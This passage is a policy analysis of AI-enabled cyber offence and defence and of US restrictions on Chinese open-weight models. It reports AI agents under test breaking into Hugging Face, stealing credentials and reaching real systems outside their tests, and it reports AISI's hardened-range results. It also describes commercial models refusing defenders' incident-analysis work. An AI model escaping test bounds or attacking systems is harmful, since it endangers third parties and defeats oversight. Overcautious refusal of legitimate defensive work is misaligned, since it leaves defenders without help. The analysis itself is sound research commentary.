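A defender-first window helps only if defenders deploy the model before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey gives the chance of this as μ/(μ+λS)·(1−exp(−(μ+λS)τ)), where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy the model, λS is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window. The fraction is the chance that defenders would deploy first if the window never closed, and the second factor reduces that chance to account for the deadline.

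With λS at 0.95, the chances are:

| Defenders' average deployment time | 2 weeks | 4 months | 7 months | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 9% | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 2% | 13% | 20% | 34% |

Zhipu gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, which on these assumptions would rarely have been enough. Four and seven months are the lower and upper ends of the capability gap AISI measured in July. After that long, an open competitor will probably end the defenders' head start, whatever the developer intends.

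Using the measured gap as the window slightly understates the defenders' chances, because λS already includes the possibility that a competitor releases a model. If an open release were the attackers' only route, the chances would be 57% and 77% for the faster defenders and 15% and 25% for the slower ones. Either way, deployment speed matters more than a few extra months. Fast defenders with a four-month window do much better than slow ones with no deadline.

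*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about head starts. It models a game in which a defender and an attacker race over the same software flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The laboratory releasing a new model decides when each side gets it.

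Giving both sides better models at the same time hardly helped the defender. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's score barely changed. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only the previous model, attack frequency fell to 0.26. The best window for Mythos Preview was 168 days.

The attacker in this game can't get the new model until the laboratory publishes it, so the result leaves out the main threat to a head start, which is attackers getting the model early. A panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues do include the time users take to install a patch, which better AI doesn't shorten in their game. Commey reduces all of this to a single deployment rate.

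The two papers therefore disagree about immediate publication mostly because they make different assumptions about defenders. Commey assumes that publication brings in many more defenders, while Landolt and colleagues model only one, who gains little when the attacker improves too. Open-source software has many maintainers, so the game in Landolt and colleagues probably underestimates the benefit of publication there. It may be more accurate for a company whose main problem is installing patches on old machines.

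### Which policy wins

Commey then compares all four policies by welfare, which is each policy's benefits minus its harms, with later years counting for less. In this version, harm rises more steeply as attackers' lead over defenders grows. Publishing weights also reduces welfare by a one-time amount because nobody can recall them. After calculating the result for the baseline values, Commey varies 13 of the inputs together in 2,048 combinations spread evenly across chosen ranges.

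| Policy | Welfare at the baseline values | Share of the 2,048 combinations won | Share won with the widest ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then publication | −1.07 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In Commey's baseline case, giving defenders access 1.72 years before publication does slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards. But Commey considered only head starts of up to two years, and warns against treating the 1.72-year figure as a recommendation. A head start that long also seems unrealistic when competitors catch up within months.

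The shares show how much of a range of assumptions favours each policy, not probabilities, and a different range gives different shares. Controlled access wins only 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges but 32.3% with wide ones, almost as many as safeguarded release. So the paper can't show that publication is usually best. Many results are also close. The defender-first window wins 642 combinations, but its lead is negligible in 118 of them.

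How quickly China or Russia could replace a withheld model is one of the less important inputs, although people argue about it. Controlled access does better in 25.3% of combinations in the quarter where well-resourced attackers find substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. Opportunistic misuse has a much larger effect. Controlled access does better in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter for misuse and 38.2% in the highest.

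The other benefits of open models, including privacy, competition and freedom from a single supplier, also matter a lot. When Commey moves them from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest, the share for controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. Someone who thinks these benefits are small could accept everything Commey says about substitutes and still prefer controlled access.

### Banning a foreign model that is already public

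All of this concerns a developer deciding whether to publish its own model. An American ban on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 is different because attackers abroad already have the weights. Commey considers a similar case, in which a state adversary already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then doesn't reduce what the adversary can do, but it may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

Once a model is public, copies exist whatever the government decides, so a ban can't undo the loss of control that came with publication. It can prevent only opportunistic misuse by people who give up when the model becomes harder to find or run. A ban is then worthwhile only if preventing that misuse outweighs the protection that defenders lose and the other benefits that users lose.

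Commey doesn't put numbers on this case, but we can estimate them from the paper's baseline values. Suppose that well-resourced attackers have the model from the start, and that a ban leaves defenders where they would have been under controlled access. The ban then removes about 0.38 a year in protection and 0.26 a year in other benefits, a total loss of 0.64. Opportunistic misuse does about 0.24 a year in harm if safeguards work as well as the paper assumes, and 0.62 if they deter nobody. On these figures, the ban would do more harm than good even if it stopped every opportunistic attacker.

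That calculation overstates the harm of a ban that covers only Chinese models, because defenders could still use American closed models and open models from elsewhere. If they could switch at once, the loss of protection would fall to about 0.13 a year, and lower still if no defenders stopped taking part. The other lost benefits would probably shrink too. A ban might then do more good than harm if it stopped a good share of opportunistic attackers, which a ban on business use would not do.

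For Chinese models, the effect of a ban therefore depends more on how good the defenders' alternatives are than on whether λS exceeds λD. A ban does defenders little harm if an American model does the same job at a similar price and accepts the same tasks, but some defenders will go without a model if the American one costs ten times as much or refuses to handle attack code.

### Assumptions most likely to fail

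The weakest assumption is probably that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. The release of a comparable open model gives everyone a substitute on the same day. If that is how most people get one, λS and λD are nearly equal, and withholding no longer gives well-resourced attackers an advantage over defenders. Opportunistic attackers also get a substitute eventually, instead of waiting forever. If a comparable open model appears seven months after a developer decides to withhold its own, opportunistic attackers go without one for those seven months, but a year after the decision, withholding makes no difference to what anyone can do.

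The equations also treat a substitute as either adequate or not, although GLM-5.3, for example, is a good substitute for writing exploits but not for running a whole intrusion. For the same withheld model, λS could therefore be quite different for an attacker who needs only an exploit than for one who wants the model to run the whole attack.

Dividing attackers into two classes may also be too simple. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing them by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These differences affect which restrictions work. Losing hosted copies, for example, would hinder a rich attacker with little skill more than a skilled one. Zhang also notes that estimating marginal risk requires agreement on what attackers could do without the model, which is hard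 to establish.

Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. At the baseline values, publishing a model with safeguards ranks below controlled access if the safeguards deter less than about 42%. The 62% figure looks optimistic for current Chinese models. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards. The tests didn't measure deterrence directly, since some people will give up after one refusal and others will never try. But 62% is still hard to believe for that model, especially when copies without safeguards are already online.

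Another omission is that defensive work can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, where they had GLM-5.3 turn published Firefox fixes into exploits. If a model helps defenders publish many more fixes, attackers with a similar model get many more clues, and the benefit depends on how quickly users install the updates. Landolt and colleagues do let the attacker work backwards from a patch, and in their results this route matters more when updates spread slowly.

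Finally, the baseline assumes that everyone can use a model as soon as its weights are public. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so most small organisations cannot run a private copy. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace the API fee with the cost of computing, engineering and checking the results. When Commey adds delays of up to nine months to the baseline, immediate publication with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders start using the model before well-resourced attackers do.

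## Who pays when foreign open models are restricted

Some American companies could stop using Chinese models almost immediately, while others would have to rebuild a product. The best evidence comes from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, which questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, over seven months. Both committees want American companies to rely less on Chinese models.

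### Three companies and their bills

Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one answers about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told US lawmakers that one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

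Anysphere would probably find it hardest to switch. It built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a Moonshot model, so a ban that covered derivatives would force it to redo its own training on a different base model. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or one that a company runs on its own servers. Without an answer, a startup in Anysphere's position would have to guess whether its main product was legal.

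The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports their broader figure, that Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly while a single copy can serve all of Airbnb's customers. Spending would be a worse measure, since Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer. On OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many models, four of the six most used models in April 2026 were Chinese. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes this partly to their low cost.

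How much a company would lose depends on what it would buy instead. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* puts the launch price of Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the best closed models, at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. If each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily tasks took 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, a task would cost 7.5 cents at Fable's prices, and a year's work would cost about $9 million. Airbnb would be unlikely to pay for a top model to summarise phone calls, and it would no longer have to pay to run Qwen, so the real increase would probably be much smaller. A company of Airbnb's size could afford the increase, but a startup whose largest expense is its AI model might not.

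Prices per token also exaggerate the savings. Kimi K3, for example, uses far more tokens than American models do, according to a Semafor column. In AISI's cyber tests, which compared the cost of finished tasks, GLM-5.2 still cost less than half as much as the American model it matched. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) credits Chinese models with about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at lower prices. That level of capability is more than enough for tasks such as sorting support tickets.

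### Scientists

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 published since 2023 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Papers that used a single family of models usually did so to study something else, while those that used several often compared them. For each of these two kinds of paper, the table gives the share that used each model family in the first half of 2026.

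| Model family | Developer | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Much of Qwen's share comes from China. Among papers that used only one model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. A Western ban would therefore disrupt perhaps one in eleven of these projects outside China, and many of those researchers could switch to another model, though switching would take time.

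Papers that compare models are a bigger problem, because nobody can test Qwen for bias or hidden flaws without running it. A ban without a research exemption would stop American scientists from investigating the risks that officials worry about. Scientists also value open weights because they can keep a copy and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may withdraw a closed model. Dunivin's own study used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to label thousands of passages as training data for the software that sorted the papers.

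### Hosting providers and users in poorer countries

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the customers Moonshot can't. American hosting providers would lose that business under a ban.

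A liability rule might also cut off access to Chinese models without formally banning them. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *Kimi K3* quotes an Axios report that the White House had considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. No one can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. A very large provider might accept the risk, but a small one would have to treat the order as a ban.

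Some American suppliers would lose Chinese customers too. The House committees cite a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. The committees want the government to scrutinise those sales.

Users in poorer countries have fewer alternatives. According to an essay in Lawfare, people in Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". The essay compares their appeal to that of Chinese telecoms equipment in Ethiopia, which seemed to come without political conditions. It describes the choice as rational but says conditions are likely to come later. American law can't stop a Malaysian company from downloading Qwen, but a company without its own hardware has to buy access from a host. If American hosts dropped Chinese models, that company would probably turn to a Chinese host, so a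 restriction meant to reduce Chinese influence could increase it there.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. They got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face's servers process uploaded data. The agents then stole passwords and keys and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend.

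Hugging Face published its own account three days later, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents had broken in. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious signals, had detected the intrusion. The staff then wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct their order, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

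Hugging Face's staff first sent the log to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company. Hugging Face calls that privacy a second benefit, so the refusals seem to have been the reason for the switch. It doesn't mention price or the model's country of origin as a reason.

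A later report by Hugging Face identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), these models "refused a large part of that work". They evidently accepted some of it.

Others soon made larger claims for GLM-5.2. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), a newspaper column by a former correspondent for Chinese state television, calls the model Hugging Face's "unlikely rescuer". According to Hugging Face, its staff fixed the weaknesses and removed the intruder, and GLM-5.2 analysed the log.

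David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, took the case as proof that American models should have no limits on tasks that Chinese models will perform. But Hugging Face had written that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a capable model they can run themselves.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, makes the best argument from the case. He argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the closed American models that had just failed it, and that nobody would have noticed this drawback until the middle of an attack. He is right that such drawbacks are hard to see in advance. But under a ban, Hugging Face could still have tried an American or European open model, though its account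 doesn't mention trying any. A weaker open model might have managed the log analysis, perhaps more slowly.

The case therefore shows that a defender can urgently need a model without a provider's safeguards, but not that the model has to be Chinese. It also doesn't show how often this happens, and most companies lack the staff and hardware that let Hugging Face run a large model at short notice. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that open source was the fastest way to give every defender the tools attackers have (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He has an interest in saying so because the company's business depends on open models, but the refusals still happened.

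Closed providers could remove part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. But a company whose policy or contracts forbid it to send stolen credentials and customer data to an outside service would still need an open-weight model from some developer.

### Sellers of rival models

A restriction would most obviously benefit the American companies that sell closed models. Lambert argues that strong open models sharply reduce these companies' profit on each sale, which leaves them less to spend on the next model and makes investors more cautious. He thinks society benefits from the lower prices and slower development. Dean Ball of OpenAI sees the same effect but dislikes it, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist".

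American developers of open models would also gain, possibly by more than the quality of their models justifies. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American startup, had recently released a strong open model called Inkling, but Lambert did not put it in the same class as Kimi K3. If the U.S. government removed Chinese models from the American market, customers who need open weights would move to these developers even if their models did not improve.

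Neither group would gain much abroad, where customers could keep using Chinese models. American companies that build on AI would pay more than their foreign competitors.

### The charge of protectionism

Critics suspect that this transfer is the purpose of the restrictions. Uren wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies to protect investment in American frontier models. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who called the inquiry political and warned of higher costs for American consumers. Beijing has an obvious interest in that argument, but several Americans made it too.

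They were reacting largely to a post by Ball. He thought an outright ban was foolish and predicted that agencies would instead issue soft guidance suggesting that Chinese models might contain backdoors. The guidance "needn't be that well justified", he wrote, because a little uncertainty would be enough to make regulated companies back away from the models. According to AI News (2026), Sacks replied that he couldn't tell whether Ball was predicting a strategy of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself, or confessing to one. Sacks added that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to remove their open-source competition.

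Ball's prediction had some basis, since the National Security Agency and a White House cyber office had considered such an advisory in 2025, according to the Axios report that Lambert quotes. In September 2026, three agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It was about copying and cited more evidence than Ball thought necessary, but a bank's compliance department might react to it much as it would to the one he predicted.

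A warning can cost a cautious company as much as a ban, because the company gives up the model either way. But an agency can issue a warning without showing that the benefit is worth the cost. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, objects to this in particular. If officials believe that China is dumping AI models, meaning selling them abroad at unfairly low prices, they can use the established remedies, which require evidence of underpricing and of harm to American firms.

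According to the article, a dumping claim would also be unlikely to succeed. A company that sells at a loss to drive out its rivals normally plans to raise prices afterwards, and it is hard to see how a laboratory could do that with a model it has given away.

The House chairmen reply that the price increases have begun. They point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, as Moonshot's does for companies that sell access to Kimi K3. They also attribute the low prices partly to state support. This partly answers the article. A developer can charge for its next model, but not much while customers can still use its previous one for free and competitors keep publishing theirs.

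A restriction can protect an industry and still address a real danger, so its supporters' motives don't determine whether it is justified. Suspicion of protectionism is strongest for measures that would help American sellers without hindering attackers, such as a ban on business use. It is weaker for safety tests that apply equally to American and Chinese models.

### The Huawei comparison

The chairmen think critics overlook the cost of waiting. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012, years before Congress had to pay $5 billion to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police forces, farmers and power companies had widely adopted its drones by the time the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

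Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies won't solve this themselves because they choose the lower upfront cost and ignore security. There is some truth in that, since a company keeps all the savings from a cheap model, while its customers bear much of the harm if someone steals their data.

But the committees' evidence suggests that most AI models are much easier to replace than a radio on a tower. DoorDash could switch models for most of its uses almost immediately, and the slowest switch would take six months. If switching stays this easy, delaying a ban would cost little, while an early ban would mainly make companies pay now for replacements they may never need.

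The comparison works better for models that companies don't know they are using. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only because an independent developer recognised it. A hospital that bought software containing such a model would not know it had a model to replace. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. This would make later replacement cheaper and would cost companies far less than giving up the models today.

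An American ban would certainly cut American users off from new Chinese models. Some people also worry that Beijing will cut off foreign users, but that is less certain and would happen later.

### Weaker code for American users

Some of the risks fall on the models' users, and a restriction could avoid these more directly. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports a test in which Alibaba's coding model, Qwen3-Coder, was 19% more likely to produce hackable code when the request mentioned an American defence contractor. The House committees cite other research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt involved politically sensitive subjects.

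The 19% is presumably a relative increase, so its importance depends on how often the model otherwise writes vulnerable code. A baseline of 20% of programs, for example, would rise to about 24%. A company that already checks its code for flaws would catch some of the extra ones. The increase could be deliberate, or the model could have picked up the pattern from its training data by accident. Either way, a defence contractor has good reason to avoid the model.

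A rule against using such models to write software for defence or critical infrastructure would avoid this cost. The committees recommend a similar rule, with a narrow waiver for federal work. The finding is a much weaker reason to stop Airbnb from using Qwen to summarise phone calls, because that work produces no code to attack. No rule on American users would affect the Chinese military, which the committees found was seeking to use DeepSeek at a cyber training facility.

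### An American alternative

The committees also asked whether American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They concluded that no American developer yet offers a model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility, and their first group of recommendations is about building one. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. The bill's plan to publicise those risks resembles the official warnings Ball predicted.

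A good American open model would make a restriction on Chinese models much less disruptive for the companies that rely on them. DoorDash could switch most of its uses within days, hosting providers would have another model to sell, and a company in Hugging Face's position could investigate an attack without anyone's permission. Anysphere would still have to retrain its product, but it would have a comparable base model to start from.

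Researchers increasingly chose Qwen even though American open models were available. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, but in the first half of 2026 it appeared in 0.7% of the papers in Dunivin's study that relied on a single model family. Llama's share of those papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. Subsidies might change that if they paid for a better American model, but a campaign to promote the existing ones probably wouldn't.

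If Chinese models are banned while American open models are still behind them, companies pay the full cost of switching to a weaker model, and American developers have less reason to hurry. Many companies will switch without a ban once a good enough American open model is available. A ban would then cost little, but attackers could download the American model too.

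## Strengthening cyber defence before capabilities spread

If attackers will eventually get capable models, defenders can use the time before then to repair the systems attackers would target with them. Anthropic tried this on a large scale in April 2026, when it gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The defenders found serious flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. At the end of August, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building working attacks.

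### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A software flaw stays useful to attackers until defenders find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, release the fix, and install it on every machine that runs the software.

AI has sped up the first step most. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox 150 and fixed them all. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and thought it raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

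Models also help to write fixes, at least when a company is repairing its own code. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Patch releases have grown as a result, and one from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, who heads Britain's NCSC, said in November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

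Installing fixes is much slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in internet-facing devices, and fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year. AI can't do much about the reasons for this delay. A hospital, for example, has to work out which machines need an update, check that its other software will still run, and find a time when it can restart them. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to get ready to install a wave of fixes for problems that had built up over decades.

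Releasing fixes faster can even make slow installation more dangerous. By convention, researchers keep a new flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner, so that users have time to update. But the patch can reveal the flaw, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed, so attackers don't need to wait for the researchers to announce it.

### What happened to the flaws Glasswing found

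The first Glasswing partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*. Within a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, with most partners finding hundreds each.

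Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. These results are separate from the partners' 10,000, although some news reports combined them. Anthropic published detailed figures only for the open-source search. The table shows the status of the serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects |
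|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw and rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the project's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

More than 90% of the findings that reviewers checked were real, so the model was accurate enough to be useful. But reviewers had checked only 28% of the serious findings, and maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them. About a third of those 530 had skipped human review because the maintainers had asked to see findings straight away. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or about 6%.

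These rates look worse than they were, because most of the reports were only a few weeks old and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system, and several maintainers asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and the 281 projects had received an average of nearly six reports each. A lone volunteer who received six reports of serious flaws and fixed them one at a time would need about three months, which is most of the lead that Glasswing gave defenders.

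In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project a fantastic PR move, finds something "fishy" in the data, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. He also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that reason weakens as patches spread. Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. AISI's tests support at least the claim about exploitation. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, defenders outside Glasswing missed less than the publicity suggested.

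Glasswing at first left out most of the world's organisations, including nearly all small firms, hospitals and local governments. Anthropic argued for starting with large companies because their software is so widely used that a single fix protects many users. This is reasonable for software that updates itself, but a town council with an old server benefits only if somebody installs the fix. Glasswing later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and Anthropic began offering its partners' tools to qualifying customers.

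Fasano and colleagues write that the aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and that those models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3's weights came out four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That was long enough for large software companies to find and fix many flaws in their own code, but probably too short for most fixes to reach every machine that needed them, especially where a volunteer had to write the fix and an understaffed IT department had to install it.

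### Other programmes for defenders

OpenAI expanded its own programme, Daybreak, in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level limits on cyber tasks. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for confirming that exploits work and for more advanced research into flaws. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed releasing a stronger model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

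| Programme | Who gets access | What they get | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations at first, later about 200 | Mythos Preview | Four to five months before a comparable open model |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer limits | None, because the ordinary version was already on sale |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Verified security professionals | Claude models without certain safeguards | None, for the same reason |
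| Zhipu's restricted release | Selected security partners | GLM-5.3 | Two weeks |

Daybreak Blue and the Cyber Verification Program mainly address the refusal of leading models to help defenders. Many defenders had run into this problem, as Hugging Face did in July when it tried to analyse a break-in. A security team can avoid it by joining such a programme in advance. These programmes can also admit far more people than Glasswing, because an attacker admitted by mistake gets a less restricted version of a model already on sale, instead of a model that nobody else has.

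Governments have also used AI models to search their own systems for security problems. AISI spent two weeks looking for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform and fixed several real ones. The British government planned a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. In both cases the organisation that found the problems could also fix them, which avoids the delay in Anthropic's open-source search.

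### The basic controls that would have stopped most attacks

On 24 November the NCSC wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen attackers do with AI. For example, replacing old authentication keys would have stopped Vapor Panda's entry into the Greek government body, and installing an available fix would have kept out the attacker who stole secrets from more than 400 organisations. Martin quotes the agency's warning that an AI agent can find in minutes "a forgotten key or an unprotected API" that people might have overlooked for years.

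AI agents have found the same weaknesses without criminals directing them. During security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

There are exceptions. An organisation can't install a patch for a flaw that nobody knows about, and the agent that attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure exploited two such flaws. Good monitoring should detect an agent that noisy, but this one took control so quickly that a person or an automated system would have had to respond almost immediately.

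On 1 December the NCSC issued more urgent advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news article from the small IT firm KBY Technologies, organisations should first take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there and move much of the rest behind a login system or a company VPN, so that only approved users can connect. On whatever is still exposed, they should install patches within hours instead of days and watch continuously for signs of a break-in.

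Organisations should next replace or remove old internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Until they do, they should assume that an attacker may already be inside. Across the rest of the network, the NCSC recommends passkeys, which can't be stolen with a fake login page, or a second login step where passkeys aren't available. It also recommends keeping tested backups and practising how to respond to an attack.

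Most of this has been standard advice for years, but patching within hours is a big change and has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A company that installs every update immediately has little chance to catch one like that. Having fewer systems reachable from the internet makes this trade-off easier, because the company only needs to rush updates to those systems.

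### A hardened network with no planted flaw

The NCSC's advice of 1 December responded to a test result that AISI published the same day. AISI's earlier cyber range, "The Last Ones", had weak defences and a route to the goal built in on purpose. Its new range, Zero Energy, had neither. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows systems, for office work, administration and research. Its protections include security software on the machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

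Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. AISI gave it one goal, to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section, and no further guidance. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it to log in without unscrambling it.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete,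 said he had expected it to hold for a lot longer.

The two successful models formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It is more worrying than a fast search for known weaknesses, because a company can't prepare for it by working through a list of them.

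But several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the machines lacked the latest patches, and no security team was watching the network. AISI also had to disable Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in a computer's memory, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Stealing such secrets is a common step towards taking over a Windows network, so disabling the feature may have helped the models a lot.

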